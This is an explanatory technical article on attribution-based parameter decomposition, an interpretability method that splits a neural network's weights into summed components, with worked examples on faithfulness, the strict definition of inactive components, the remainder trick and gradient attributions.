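# Attribution-based parameter decomposition of neural networks

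## What the method is for and the ideas it needs

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits the weights of a trained neural network into parts, each meant to carry out one piece of the network's computation. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of neural networks to try to recover the algorithms they have learned. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey developed APD at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and published it in January 2025.

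So far APD has worked only on toy models, networks so small and artificial that researchers know in advance, or think they know, what the right parts are. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) said that APD needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be used on anything larger. In June 2025 three of that paper's five authors published a replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), and called APD "impractical" (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has since applied an adversarial version of SPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny next to commercial systems. Both successors keep mainly APD's statement of the problem. They look for nearly the same kind of parts but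 find them by other means.

### Known weights, unknown parts

A neural network is a sequence of matrices with simple nonlinear functions between them. The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights. A forward pass turns an input, which is a list of numbers, into an output. It multiplies the input by the first matrix, applies the nonlinear function, multiplies the result by the next matrix, and so on. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The lists of numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. Training uses the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which some quantity (here the network's error) changes when that weight changes slightly. The network learns its task through a great many small shifts of all its weights in the direction that lowers the error.

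Anyone with a copy of the network can read the exact value of every weight, but can't tell from those values alone which weights work together or what computation they perform.

The obvious candidates for a network's parts are its neurons, attention heads and layers. A neuron is a single entry in a list of activations, and an attention head is a unit in a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the problems with each candidate. Early work studied neurons one at a time, but researchers found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Attention heads have the same problem. Layers seem too coarse, and some representations appear to span more than one.

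### The parameter vector, and rank

APD starts by ignoring the architecture's divisions and listing every entry of every weight matrix in a single vector, the network's parameter vector. A network with one 2-by-5 matrix and one 5-by-2 matrix has a parameter vector of twenty numbers. This step loses no information, because the matrices can always be rebuilt from the vector.

A parameter component is a vector of the same length as the network's parameter vector, so it is itself a complete set of weights for the same network, perhaps with zeros in most places. Because vectors can be added, one can run the network on one component alone or on the sum of several. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter space is the natural place to look for mechanisms, because training stores whatever a network learns in its parameters. The space also contains the full parameter vector, which does everything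 the network does, and the zero vector, which does nothing, with candidates for individual mechanisms somewhere between them.

APD can split a single weight across components, so a weight of 3 may be 5 in one component and −2 in another. Daniel Filan found this odd when he interviewed Sharkey for his podcast in June 2025 (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*). Sharkey replied that an interpreter shouldn't presume which directions matter. If directions that line up with a network's neurons do matter, APD ought to find them without assuming so in advance.

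One more piece of algebra is necessary, because APD uses it to judge how complicated a component is. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The simplest matrix that does anything has rank one, and every rank-one matrix is an outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. Take $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0, 3)$. Their outer product is

$$uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 6 \\ 1 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

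Multiplying this matrix by an input $x$ always gives a multiple of $u$, and the multiple is the dot product of $v$ and $x$. For the input $(1, 5, 1)$, the dot product is $1 + 0 + 3 = 4$, so the output is $4u = (8, 4)$. The 5 has no effect because the second entry of $v$ is 0. The output of a rank-one matrix thus depends on only one direction in the input and always lies along one direction. A rank-two matrix is a sum of two rank-one matrices, and so on for higher ranks.

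### Superposition

Neurons fail as units partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features (loosely, properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in networks that compress an input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. With five features and a middle layer of two numbers, such a network represents each feature as an arrow in a plane. At most two arrows in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the five representations must overlap. After training, the arrows often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

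This can work when only one feature is on. Suppose it is feature 1, and the arrows have length one. Taking the dot product with each feature's arrow gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours (the cosine of 72 degrees) and about −0.81 for the two on the far side. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset added before the ReLU removes the 0.31s, so only feature 1 comes through. If features 1 and 3 are both on, the scheme fails, because each of them reads 0.19 while feature 2, which lies between them and is off, reads 0.62. Superposition of this kind therefore depends on sparse inputs, where most features are off most of the time.

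Elhage and colleagues suspected that the pentagon's tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists work in which a different training objective or correlated inputs produced other arrangements. The pentagon matters less for APD than the general point that a network can use more directions than it has dimensions, and that none of those directions needs to line up with a neuron.

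### Sparse autoencoders and the origin of APD

Sparse autoencoders can in principle undo superposition, unlike standard tools such as principal component analysis, which can't return more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It expands them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from a dictionary of directions, one per number. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognise. But the rebuilt activations are not very accurate. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4 left it performing like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Larger dictionaries also tend to split a feature into ever finer ones ("feature splitting"),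 with no obvious place to stop. The dictionary lists its directions as separate items and doesn't explain the geometry between them: in some language models, for example, the days of the week lie in order around a circle. It also isn't clear how to apply the technique to a computation that several attention heads share.

These complaints differ in strength. Researchers still argue over whether feature splitting is a fault, and better training might reduce the errors. The objection that most directly motivates APD is that activations are the results of a computation, so even a perfect dictionary of them would not explain how the weights produce one set of activations from another, which is what mechanistic interpretability was meant to explain.

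Sharkey came to this view after working on sparse autoencoders early. He told Filan that APD came out of his own growing list of conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders and Bushnaq's thinking about what might serve as a theoretical foundation for decomposing networks. In October 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel had published work on how one network can hold many small circuits in superposition, and the APD paper builds on that theory. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Sharkey had the idea of splitting the parameters into sparsely used directions and sketched the first versions of the training objectives. Bushnaq, with help from Mendel, worked out a better way to measure which components an input uses. Heimersheim and Mendel were responsible for challenging the central idea, and Braun ran most of the experiments.

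Earlier attempts to decompose attention layers also motivated the method. Sharkey had supervised several that added sparse autoencoders or related tools in various places. They made some progress, but he found the approach conceptually unsatisfying and wanted a method that would not need to be redesigned for each new architecture. Every neural network has a parameter vector, so a method that works on parameter vectors should in theory apply to all of them.

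Decomposing the weights also suggests an answer to feature splitting. Braun and colleagues imagine a layer that only applies one fixed linear map to its inputs. A dictionary trained on that layer could keep adding finer entries, each active on fewer inputs. Components of the weights must add up to the weights, which prevents this splitting, and the best decomposition is a single component containing the whole map. Their case on feature geometry is more speculative. Sharkey guesses that the directions for Einstein and for lederhosen are similar because the network later applies some of the same German-related computation to both. He conceded that finding those computations might only leave a similar puzzle to explain.

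### What should count as a mechanism

The paper illustrates its goal with a language model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may belong to many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space implements the fact, with nonzero entries wherever those weights are. When the model needs the fact to process an input, changing the weights along that vector would change the output. On all other inputs, subtracting the vector from the network's weights would leave the output unchanged. The paper doesn't test this conjecture on a language model.

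Ablation means removing something, wholly or partly, to see whether the output changes. Filan and Sharkey illustrate the idea with a car. Removing the brakes would not affect the journey on a stretch of road where the driver never brakes, but it would on a stretch with a red light. That difference distinguishes the brakes from the engine. A speedometer that runs whenever the engine runs, on every trip examined, is harder to separate from it. The result of a decomposition therefore depends on the inputs, and a narrow set of inputs can leave two mechanisms combined that a wider set would have separated.

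The authors ask three things of a decomposition:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the weights of the original network.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, which APD measures by the total rank of its matrices.

They derive these three criteria from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one, and they call components that satisfy all three the network's mechanisms. This definition doesn't settle whether a real network has one true set of mechanisms, and Sharkey told Filan he hadn't made up his mind. There may instead be many equivalent descriptions, of which people simply prefer the shortest.

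Each criterion rules out a useless answer that the others would allow. Without simplicity, the whole network could serve as a single component. It would add up to the network's weights, and every input would need only one component, but the decomposition would explain nothing about the network. Without faithfulness, the components could reproduce the network's outputs using a quite different mechanism, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

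Describing a network neuron by neuron can be accurate and use simple components, but it isn't minimal. A network with one hidden layer can be split into one component per neuron, made up of that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. These components sum exactly to the original network, and each is simple because it contains only a single row of one matrix and a single column of the next. Suppose, though, that the fact about the sky depends on six neurons, each of which also serves a dozen other facts. An account of one sentence about the sky then needs six components, all full of weights that have nothing to do with the sky. A decomposition that gathered the relevant share of all six neurons into one vector would need only one component. Braun and colleagues reject the neuron-by-neuron description because it is longer than necessary and each of its components does several unrelated jobs.

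The three criteria together are not enough, because components unrelated to the network's real workings can sum to its weights and still reproduce its output one at a time. A further requirement is meant to rule these out. It must be possible to remove any combination of the components an input doesn't use, fully or partly, without changing the output.

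## Components that sum to the weights, and what makes one inactive

APD works with a fixed number $C$ of parameter components, $P_1, \dots, P_C$. Each is a list of $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the number of weights in the target network (the trained network under study). Whoever runs the method picks $C$ in advance. The components start out random, and training then adjusts every entry of every one of them. If $\theta^*$ is the target network's parameter vector, the faithfulness criterion is

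$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c .$$

APD pursues this equation through a penalty. Braun and colleagues take the gap between the target weight and the components' total at every position, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_{l,i,j}\Big(\theta^*_{l,i,j} - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,l,i,j}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $l$ picks out a weight matrix, and $i$ and $j$ pick out a row and column in it. Suppose a weight is 3 and three components hold 5, −2.5 and 0.3 in its place. They total 2.8, so this weight adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the loss. (The body of the paper describes the loss as a mean of the squares, and the appendix gives the plain sum. The choice affects only how heavily this loss counts against the others.)

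The sum condition alone is easy to meet, because $C-1$ components can be filled with arbitrary numbers and the last set to the weights minus their sum. The condition gives $N$ equations for $CN$ unknowns, so picking out a meaningful decomposition depends almost entirely on the other requirements.

### Matching the weights and matching the behaviour

"Faithfulness" already had another meaning in interpretability, where researchers call a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's parts, behaviourally faithful if it reproduces what the whole network does on some task. Braun and colleagues point out that their criterion is stricter. Components that sum to $\theta^*$ must reproduce the target network's behaviour when they all run together, whereas a network can match that behaviour with different weights.

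The smallest example is a network with one hidden neuron, which computes $w_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}}x)$. Suppose both weights of the target network are 1. A network with $w_{\text{in}} = 2$ and $w_{\text{out}} = \tfrac12$ gives the same output for every $x$, because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. Components that sum to $(2, \tfrac12)$ would therefore reproduce the target's behaviour but have a faithfulness loss of $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$.

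These two networks arguably use the same mechanism, and the loss penalizes a trivial difference between them. But larger networks can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, and a behavioural test can't distinguish those cases from this harmless one.

### Negative entries, and the biases

A component may hold a negative number where the target network's weight is positive. When Filan asked about this, Sharkey said he wasn't sure that any part of APD's objective explicitly favours directions that line up with neurons.

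The APD paper concedes that such entries look odd and observes that a standard tool of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, also produces them. That tool writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices along perpendicular directions. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The split is sensible even though one piece has negative entries and the full matrix on the left has only positive ones. For the input $(1, 1)$, the full matrix and the all-1.5 matrix both give $(3, 3)$, and the matrix with negative entries gives zero. For the input $(1, -1)$, the full matrix and the matrix with negative entries both give $(1, -1)$, and the all-1.5 matrix gives zero. So each piece is inactive on an input where the other produces the whole output, which is the kind of division APD aims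 to find.

Some earlier methods isolate a function by multiplying every weight by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. These masks cannot turn the weight of 1 in the top right corner into 1.5, so those methods cannot find this split. Braun and colleagues argue that these masks favour parts aligned with single weights or neurons, and that there is no general reason to expect training to produce such alignment.

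APD doesn't split up the biases, which are constants that a network adds to each neuron's total before applying the nonlinear function. It could, because a bias is mathematically one more column of the weight matrix, multiplying an input that always equals 1. For simplicity, Braun and colleagues put all the biases into a component of their own that runs on every input, and Bushnaq and colleagues did the same in SPD. This leaves the decomposition slightly incomplete. In the toy model of superposition, each feature's mechanism ought to include the small negative bias that filters out interference from the other features in the pentagon, but the decomposition doesn't assign that bias to the feature.

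### Two definitions of "inactive"

Most components should be inactive on any given input. Write $f(x|\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if component $c$ is active on $x$ and 0 if it isn't. The weak definition of "inactive" requires that the network still work when all the inactive components are gone:

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c} s_c(x)P_c\Big) \approx f(x|\theta^*), \qquad \text{with far fewer than } C \text{ components active.}$$

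The strict definition requires that it still work when they are partly gone, in any combination. Give every active component the coefficient 1 and every inactive component any coefficient $m_c$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c} m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x|\theta^*) \qquad \text{for every such choice of the } m_c.$$

Braun and colleagues express this condition in terms of ablation curves. Along each curve, every coefficient starts at 1, where the network is whole, and moves to its final value without reversing direction. The output must hold steady along every such curve. This is equivalent to requiring a steady output for every combination of partial removals, because each combination lies on some curve.

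If there are two inactive components, their coefficients define a point in a square. The corner $(1,1)$ is the whole network, and $(0,0)$ is the network without either component. The weak definition concerns only $(0,0)$, since $(1,1)$ is automatically right if the components sum to the weights. The strict definition covers the entire square. With 98 inactive components, the square becomes a 98-dimensional cube with more than $10^{29}$ corners, so nobody can check the strict definition exhaustively. APD uses gradient attributions, which approximate the effect of removing each component, to estimate whether the strict definition roughly holds.

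The simplest case in which the two definitions give different results is when components cancel. Suppose that on some input one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both can count as inactive under the weak definition. Removing only one shifts the output by 5, so both are active under the strict definition. That seems right, since each has a large effect that is hidden only because the other cancels it.

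### The remainder trick

Braun and colleagues introduced the strict definition to rule out a particular kind of sham decomposition. Take $C-1$ expert networks with the same architecture as the target, each able to do one of the target's tasks, and each trained separately so that its weights have nothing to do with the target's. Use their parameter vectors as the first $C-1$ components. Then define the last component as the remainder,

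$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c .$$

The components now sum exactly to the target network's weights by construction. On any input, the expert for the relevant task is enough by itself. The decomposition is faithful and minimal and passes the weak test, but it contains no information about how the target network works.

A network with two weights is enough to see this in numbers. Let it compute $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ with target weights $(1, 1)$, and suppose the only inputs it ever gets are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The correct output is 1 both times. Let the expert for $(1,0)$ be $P_A = (1, 7)$ and the expert for $(0,1)$ be $P_B = (-4, 1)$. The 7 and the −4 are made up, and neither affects its own expert's task. The remainder is $R = (1,1) - P_A - P_B = (4, -7)$. On the input $(1, 0)$, where $P_A$ is supposed to be the only active component:

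| Components running | Weights | Output on $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $(1, 1)$ | 1 |
| $P_A$ only | $(1, 7)$ | 1 |
| $P_A$ and half of each other component | $(1, 4)$ | 1 |
| $P_A$ and $R$ | $(5, 0)$ | 5 |
| $P_A$ and $P_B$ | $(-3, 8)$ | −3 |

The weak test uses only the row for $P_A$ alone, and the sham passes. The strict test also uses the last two rows, where the sham fails badly. The middle row shows that partial removal isn't enough to expose the sham. If $P_B$ and $R$ are scaled down at the same rate, they keep cancelling each other, at least in a network this simple. The fault appears only when one is scaled down more than the other, so the definition needs the words "in any combination".

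Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme version in their work on the four-layer language model. They imagine one component for each training input, built to return the right output for that input, plus a remainder that never counts as active. Someone could build this without looking inside the target network. It amounts to a lookup table of the training set and would not help with new inputs.

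They also give a more constructive reason to want the strict definition. Suppose one set of components explains the network's behaviour on input $x_1$ and another explains it on $x_2$. Under the strict definition, running both sets together still gives the right output on both inputs, because adding the components needed for one input doesn't change the output on the other. Explanations of single inputs can then be merged step by step into an explanation of the whole network. The sham decomposition lacks this property, since running $P_A$ and $P_B$ together, as in the table's last row, gives −3 instead of 1.

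The strict definition can also be too strict. If 1,000 inactive components each have a tiny effect on some output, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01, the effects cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each component stays, the leftover effect is typically around 0.16, but removing exactly the 500 that add leaves an error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues worry that a decomposition most people would call correct could fail because a hostile choice of removals makes small effects add up when they would otherwise mostly cancel. They have no settled view of how much robustness to require, and suggest asking which removals a researcher would realistically want to make. That seems sensible, though it makes the definition of "mechanism" depend on what the researcher plans to do.

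### The assumption of parameter linearity

The sum condition and the strict definition together describe a network whose mechanisms combine by addition of their weights. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity, and they call any method that relies on it linear parameter decomposition. If a network's real mechanisms combine in some other way, no method of this kind will find them.

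It is easy to see how the assumption could fail. Take a network of two matrices with no nonlinear function between them, and two components, one with matrices $A_1$ and $B_1$ and the other with $A_2$ and $B_2$. Adding the weights gives

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2)x = B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x + B_1A_2x + B_2A_1x .$$

Adding the weights therefore adds the two computations and also creates two cross terms, in which half of one mechanism feeds into half of the other. On an input $x$ that should use only $A_1$ and $B_1$, every term except $B_1A_1x$ must be near zero. If $A_2x$ is zero, two of the three unwanted terms vanish. The last one, $B_2A_1x$, vanishes only if $B_2$ also maps the hidden activations produced by $A_1$ to zero. This happens automatically when the two mechanisms use separate neurons. When they share neurons, as some must if a network has more mechanisms than neurons, some interference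 is likely, and the assumption holds only if the interference is small or a nonlinear function such as a ReLU removes it.

One reason to think it can be small comes from theories of computation in superposition, which are mathematical constructions of networks that compute more things than they have neurons. According to Braun and colleagues, the existing constructions add together the weights of many small circuits and satisfy the strict definition up to an error about as large as the noise already in the network's outputs. This shows that networks of the required kind are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. One of the constructions is by Bushnaq and Mendel, who are two of those colleagues, so the theory isn't quite independent evidence.

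Braun and colleagues also tested this directly on a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. After decomposing the network with APD, they ran it 10,000 times on an input that uses only one of the functions, removing a random half of the components each time. The output changed only slightly when they kept the component for that function, but a great deal when they removed it. They found the same broad pattern over the whole range of training inputs, with exceptions where a component also carried part of another function.

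This is decent evidence for random removals in one small network, but weaker evidence for the strict definition, because the experiment removed components completely rather than partly and didn't search for the worst combination. Passing this test also doesn't prove that the components are the right ones. Bushnaq and colleagues later disputed how APD had split one of this network's two trained matrices.

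When Apollo Research announced the APD paper on a forum, a commenter asked why it didn't cite work on task arithmetic, in which researchers add and subtract the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Some of that work tries to identify the conditions under which weights behave linearly. A co-author replied that various observations suggesting linearity in weight space had informed the paper, but that task arithmetic is mostly about editing a model or comparing two similar ones. This limits how much task arithmetic can support APD, because being able to add two small changes to a network without much interference doesn't imply that the network itself is a sum of separable parts.

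For models larger than toys, the question is empirical, and the first results from a language model are mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model by searching for the most damaging removals among pieces that were supposed to be unimportant. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged and grows as they move away from the originals. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps, which means the predictions had been wrecked. The decomposition may have been imperfect, the real mechanisms may be less separable than the assumption requires, or the search may have exploited noise that arguably shouldn't count, and it isn't clear from the experiment which explanation is right.

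### Does faithfulness prevent feature splitting?

Braun and colleagues' argument that the sum condition protects APD from feature splitting, with its example of a layer that only applies a linear map, rests on one step: adding components to a decomposition that already sums to the weights would spoil the sum. That step is too quick. Training adjusts all the components at once, so the existing ones can shrink to make room. Replacing a component $P$ with two copies of $\tfrac12P$ leaves the sum as it was. If something prevents splitting, it has to be the combination of the sum with what each component must do when it runs, and a small case makes this clearer. (Neither the case nor the proofs that follow are from the APD papers.)

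Let a layer apply the 2-by-2 identity matrix $I$, which returns every input unchanged. Let its inputs be five vectors of length one, $w_1$ to $w_5$, that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. A dictionary prone to splitting would give each of the five its own entry. Components can do something similar, because

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tfrac25\, w_jw_j^\top = I .$$

So five rank-one pieces sum exactly to a rank-two matrix, and faithfulness has no objection. But give the piece for $w_1$ its own input and it returns

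$$\tfrac25\, w_1(w_1^\top w_1) = \tfrac25\, w_1 .$$

The piece for $w_1$ passes on only two fifths of the input. The other three fifths come from the remaining pieces, about 0.08 from the two neighbours of $w_1$ and about 0.52 from the two corners on the far side. No piece is sufficient alone, so all five have to be active on every input, whereas a single component containing $I$ is enough. Scaling the pieces up to $w_jw_j^\top$ makes each of them sufficient, but then they sum to $2.5I$ instead of $I$, and the faithfulness loss is $2 \times 1.5^2 = 4.5$.

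If rank-one pieces sum to the $d$-dimensional identity matrix and each maps some nonzero vector to itself, there must be exactly $d$ of them. Suppose $uv^\top$ maps a nonzero vector $x$ to itself, so that $u(v^\top x) = x$. Then $x$ is a multiple of $u$, so the piece also maps $u$ to itself. That gives $u(v^\top u) = u$, and therefore $v^\top u = 1$. The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace of $uv^\top$ is the dot product $v^\top u$, so every such piece has trace 1. Traces add, and the identity has trace $d$, so the number of pieces must be $d$. In two dimensions, for example, two such pieces can sum to the identity but five can't.

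The proof requires every piece to have rank one and to carry its own vector exactly. Relaxing exactness changes the count only modestly. A rank-one piece that returns a fraction $\alpha$ of its own vector has trace $\alpha$, so $C$ pieces with the same fraction must satisfy $C\alpha = d$. For the pentagon, this gives $\alpha = \tfrac25$, as found above. If each piece had to return only 90% of its vector, 100 dimensions would have room for 111 pieces. Relaxing the rank matters more, because a higher-rank piece can carry its vector exactly without adding to the total trace. For example, the matrix with 1 and −1 on its diagonal carries the vector $(1,0)$ exactly and has trace 0.

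That makes the remainder trick possible again. Adding a sixth component, $R = -1.5I$, to the five full-size pieces $w_jw_j^\top$ makes the sum exactly $I$. One piece is sufficient on each pentagon input, and $R$ can count as inactive on all of them. This decomposition is faithful and passes the weak test with one active component per input, but it splits the identity five ways. So faithfulness doesn't prevent feature splitting, even when each piece must also be sufficient on its own for its input.

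The strict definition does prevent it. With $R$ restored, the piece for $w_1$ returns $w_1 - 1.5w_1 = -0.5w_1$, which points the wrong way. More generally, suppose each component $P_c$ is the only active one on some nonzero input $x_c$ to a $d$-dimensional identity layer. The strict definition, taken exactly, requires $P_cx_c = x_c$. It also requires $P_jx_c = 0$ for every other component $j$, since adding that component back must change nothing. If some weighted sum of these inputs is zero, $\sum_c a_cx_c = 0$, then applying any $P_j$ to both sides leaves $a_jx_j = 0$, so every coefficient is zero. The inputs are therefore linearly independent, and a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ independent vectors, so there are at most $d$ such components. This argument works for components of any rank and doesn't use the sum condition.

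The limit applies to splitting an identity map and doesn't rule out superposition. The matrix that compresses five features into two dimensions has rank two, but its input space has five dimensions. The five feature inputs are independent in that space, so the matrix can have five separate components.

Bushnaq and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in the language-model work, where they say the key reason their method avoids feature splitting is the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Their example is a two-dimensional mechanism that training might otherwise split into many narrow pieces, each fitted to one activation vector. Random or adversarially chosen removals would leave several of those pieces active at once, making the output too large and pointing it in the wrong direction.

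APD does not impose the strict definition, so its protection against sham decompositions depends on how well it chooses the active components. This protection would work in the pentagon case. Removing the remainder $R$ changes the output by 1.5, while removing the correct piece changes it by 1. Gradient attributions are exact for a linear map, so they would rank $R$ first. The sham decomposition would then run with $R$ active and give the wrong answer.

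Most of the experimental support comes from APD's successors. SPD split an identity matrix inside a toy model into only as many rank-one pieces as the matrix had dimensions, whereas APD failed on that model. In the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversarial method with half, one, two and four times their usual number of available pieces, and the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders used nearly every extra entry.

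## Choosing the active components: gradient attributions and top-k selection

APD has to choose the active components for every input it trains on. Under the strict definition, a choice is correct if removing any combination of the other components doesn't change the output. Braun and colleagues say that checking this exactly would take an infeasible amount of compute, because it would require one forward pass for every combination of removals, repeated on every input at every training step.

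Removing the components one at a time would take far less computation and still be informative. On the 50-neuron network, for which Braun and colleagues used 130 components, it would take 130 passes per input. APD instead uses derivatives to estimate the effect of each removal. This takes one forward pass, then one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) for each of the network's outputs, however many components there are. On a network with 100 outputs, this does not meaningfully reduce computation compared with 130 removals. It reduces computation when components greatly outnumber outputs, but language models have a great many outputs, one for every word or word fragment in their vocabulary. Braun and colleagues mention that a random-sampling technique from physics might reduce the backward passes to one. For example, one could give every output a random plus or minus sign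 and differentiate the signed total. The square of the result is correct on average because the cross terms between different outputs average to zero.

### The attribution formula

Braun and colleagues first estimate the effect of component $c$ on each output $o$ separately:

$$g_{c,o}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_{c,i}\,\frac{\partial f_o}{\partial\theta_i}(x|\theta^*) .$$

Here $i$ runs over all $N$ weights of the network. The derivative is the rate at which output number $o$ changes as one weight changes, measured at the target network's own weights. Multiplying it by the component's entry for that weight, and adding over all the weights, gives the rate at which the output changes as the whole component grows or shrinks in proportion. Removing a component means shrinking it by 100%. If the rate stayed the same all the way down, $g_{c,o}(x)$ would equal the change in the output, apart from its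 sign. The attribution combines the estimates for all $d_L$ outputs:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{g_{c,1}(x)^2 + \dots + g_{c,d_L}(x)^2}{d_L}} .$$

Squaring the estimates, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives the typical size of the change in one output.

Because the sum comes before the square, a component's entries can cancel each other within one output, as they do when the network runs, but a rise in one output can't cancel a fall in another. In the earlier split of a 2-by-2 matrix, one piece has 1.5 everywhere and the other has rows $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$. On the input $(1, 1)$, the second piece contributes 0 to each output, so its attribution is correctly 0. A sum of absolute values, which Filan asked Sharkey about, would wrongly give this inactive piece an attribution of 1.

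Filan also asked whether the method would count a car's brakes as always active, since pressing the pedal slightly always slows the car. Sharkey answered that the gradient is meant to approximate the effect of removing the brakes. The formula is at least roughly consistent with this answer, because it considers only changes along the component itself. In the car, that would mean making the brakes slightly stronger or weaker with the pedal still up, which wouldn't affect the car's speed.

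### The pentagon, worked through

The five-feature model of superposition is small enough that we can compare the estimate with the true value. It computes $\text{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$, where the five columns of $W$ are the arrows of the pentagon. In this example, the arrows have length 1, every entry of $b$ is −0.35, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, output 1 is $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$ and the other four are negative, so the model returns 0.65 for feature 1 and 0 for the others.

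The right component for feature 1 holds the first column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiply it by a number $m$, so that $m = 1$ is the trained network and $m = 0$ is removal. The model uses $W$ twice, once to compress the input and once to reconstruct it, so output 1 becomes $\text{ReLU}(m^2 - 0.35)$. Its derivative at $m = 1$ is 2. The other four outputs have derivative 0 because their ReLUs are off, and the attribution is

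$$A_1 = \sqrt{\tfrac15\,(2^2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)} \approx 0.89 .$$

The component for feature 2 has an attribution of 0 because feature 2 is off and the ReLU holds output 2 at zero. The other three components also have attributions of 0.

The ranking is therefore right, but the estimated size of the effect is wrong. Removing the component for feature 1 lowers its output from 0.65 to 0, while the first-order estimate is a drop of 2. Most of the gap comes from using the matrix twice, since $m^2$ falls by only 1 between $m = 1$ and $m = 0$, although its slope at $m = 1$ is 2. The ReLU accounts for the rest because the output can't fall below zero, which it reaches once 41% of the component is removed.

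APD uses only the order of the attributions, so an error like this matters only if it affects some components more than others, which it can. In a chain of $n$ matrices with no nonlinearity, a component that supplies the whole path has an output proportional to $m^n$, and the estimate is $n$ times the true effect. So a mechanism spread over four matrices could outrank an equally important one in a single matrix.

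Even on the pentagon, the calculation overstates how well the method works, since it starts from components that are already correct. Braun and colleagues got their results on this model only by taking the derivatives from the sum of the components during training, instead of from the target network. This change didn't help on their other models. They suspect that five features in two dimensions interfere with each other too much for APD to train reliably.

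### Where the ranking fails

A ReLU can cause an important component to get zero attribution. Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(x(a - b))$, where $x$ is positive and the weights $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ are separate components. The quantity inside the ReLU is $-x$, so the output is 0 and small changes to either weight don't affect it. Both derivatives are therefore zero. But removing $b$ changes the output from 0 to $x$. Under the strict definition $b$ is active and $a$ isn't, since with $b$ in place one can remove any part of $a$ without effect. The attributions are tied at zero, and if APD breaks the tie in favour of $a$, it runs the network with $a$ alone and gets $x$ instead of 0.

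Attention heads have a similar problem, which both the APD paper and Sharkey acknowledge. A head scores each position in the text, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights set how much information the head takes from each position. Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 0, and one component supplies the entire 10. The first position then gets a weight of 0.99995. The softmax is saturated, so small changes in the score hardly move the weight, and the derivative is only about 0.000045. Multiplying this by 10 gives an estimated effect of 0.00045. Removing the component leaves two scores of 0 and two weights of 0.5, a change about 1,100 times larger than the estimate. If that first weight were the network's output, a trivial component that shifts it by 0.001 would rank above the component responsible for nearly all of it.

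When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced APD with SPD, they criticised APD's use of gradients. They wrote that attribution methods are often poor approximations of causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks, and that the mistakes feed into training. A wrong attribution activates the wrong component, which is then trained to do another component's job. Systematic errors push the whole decomposition in a wrong direction. This plausibly explains why APD was fragile, but SPD also dropped the fixed number of active components and the simplicity loss, so we can't tell from its better results how much of APD's fragility came from gradients. Sharkey did tell Filan that gradient attributions were to blame for the team's great difficulty decomposing a simple network built by hand.

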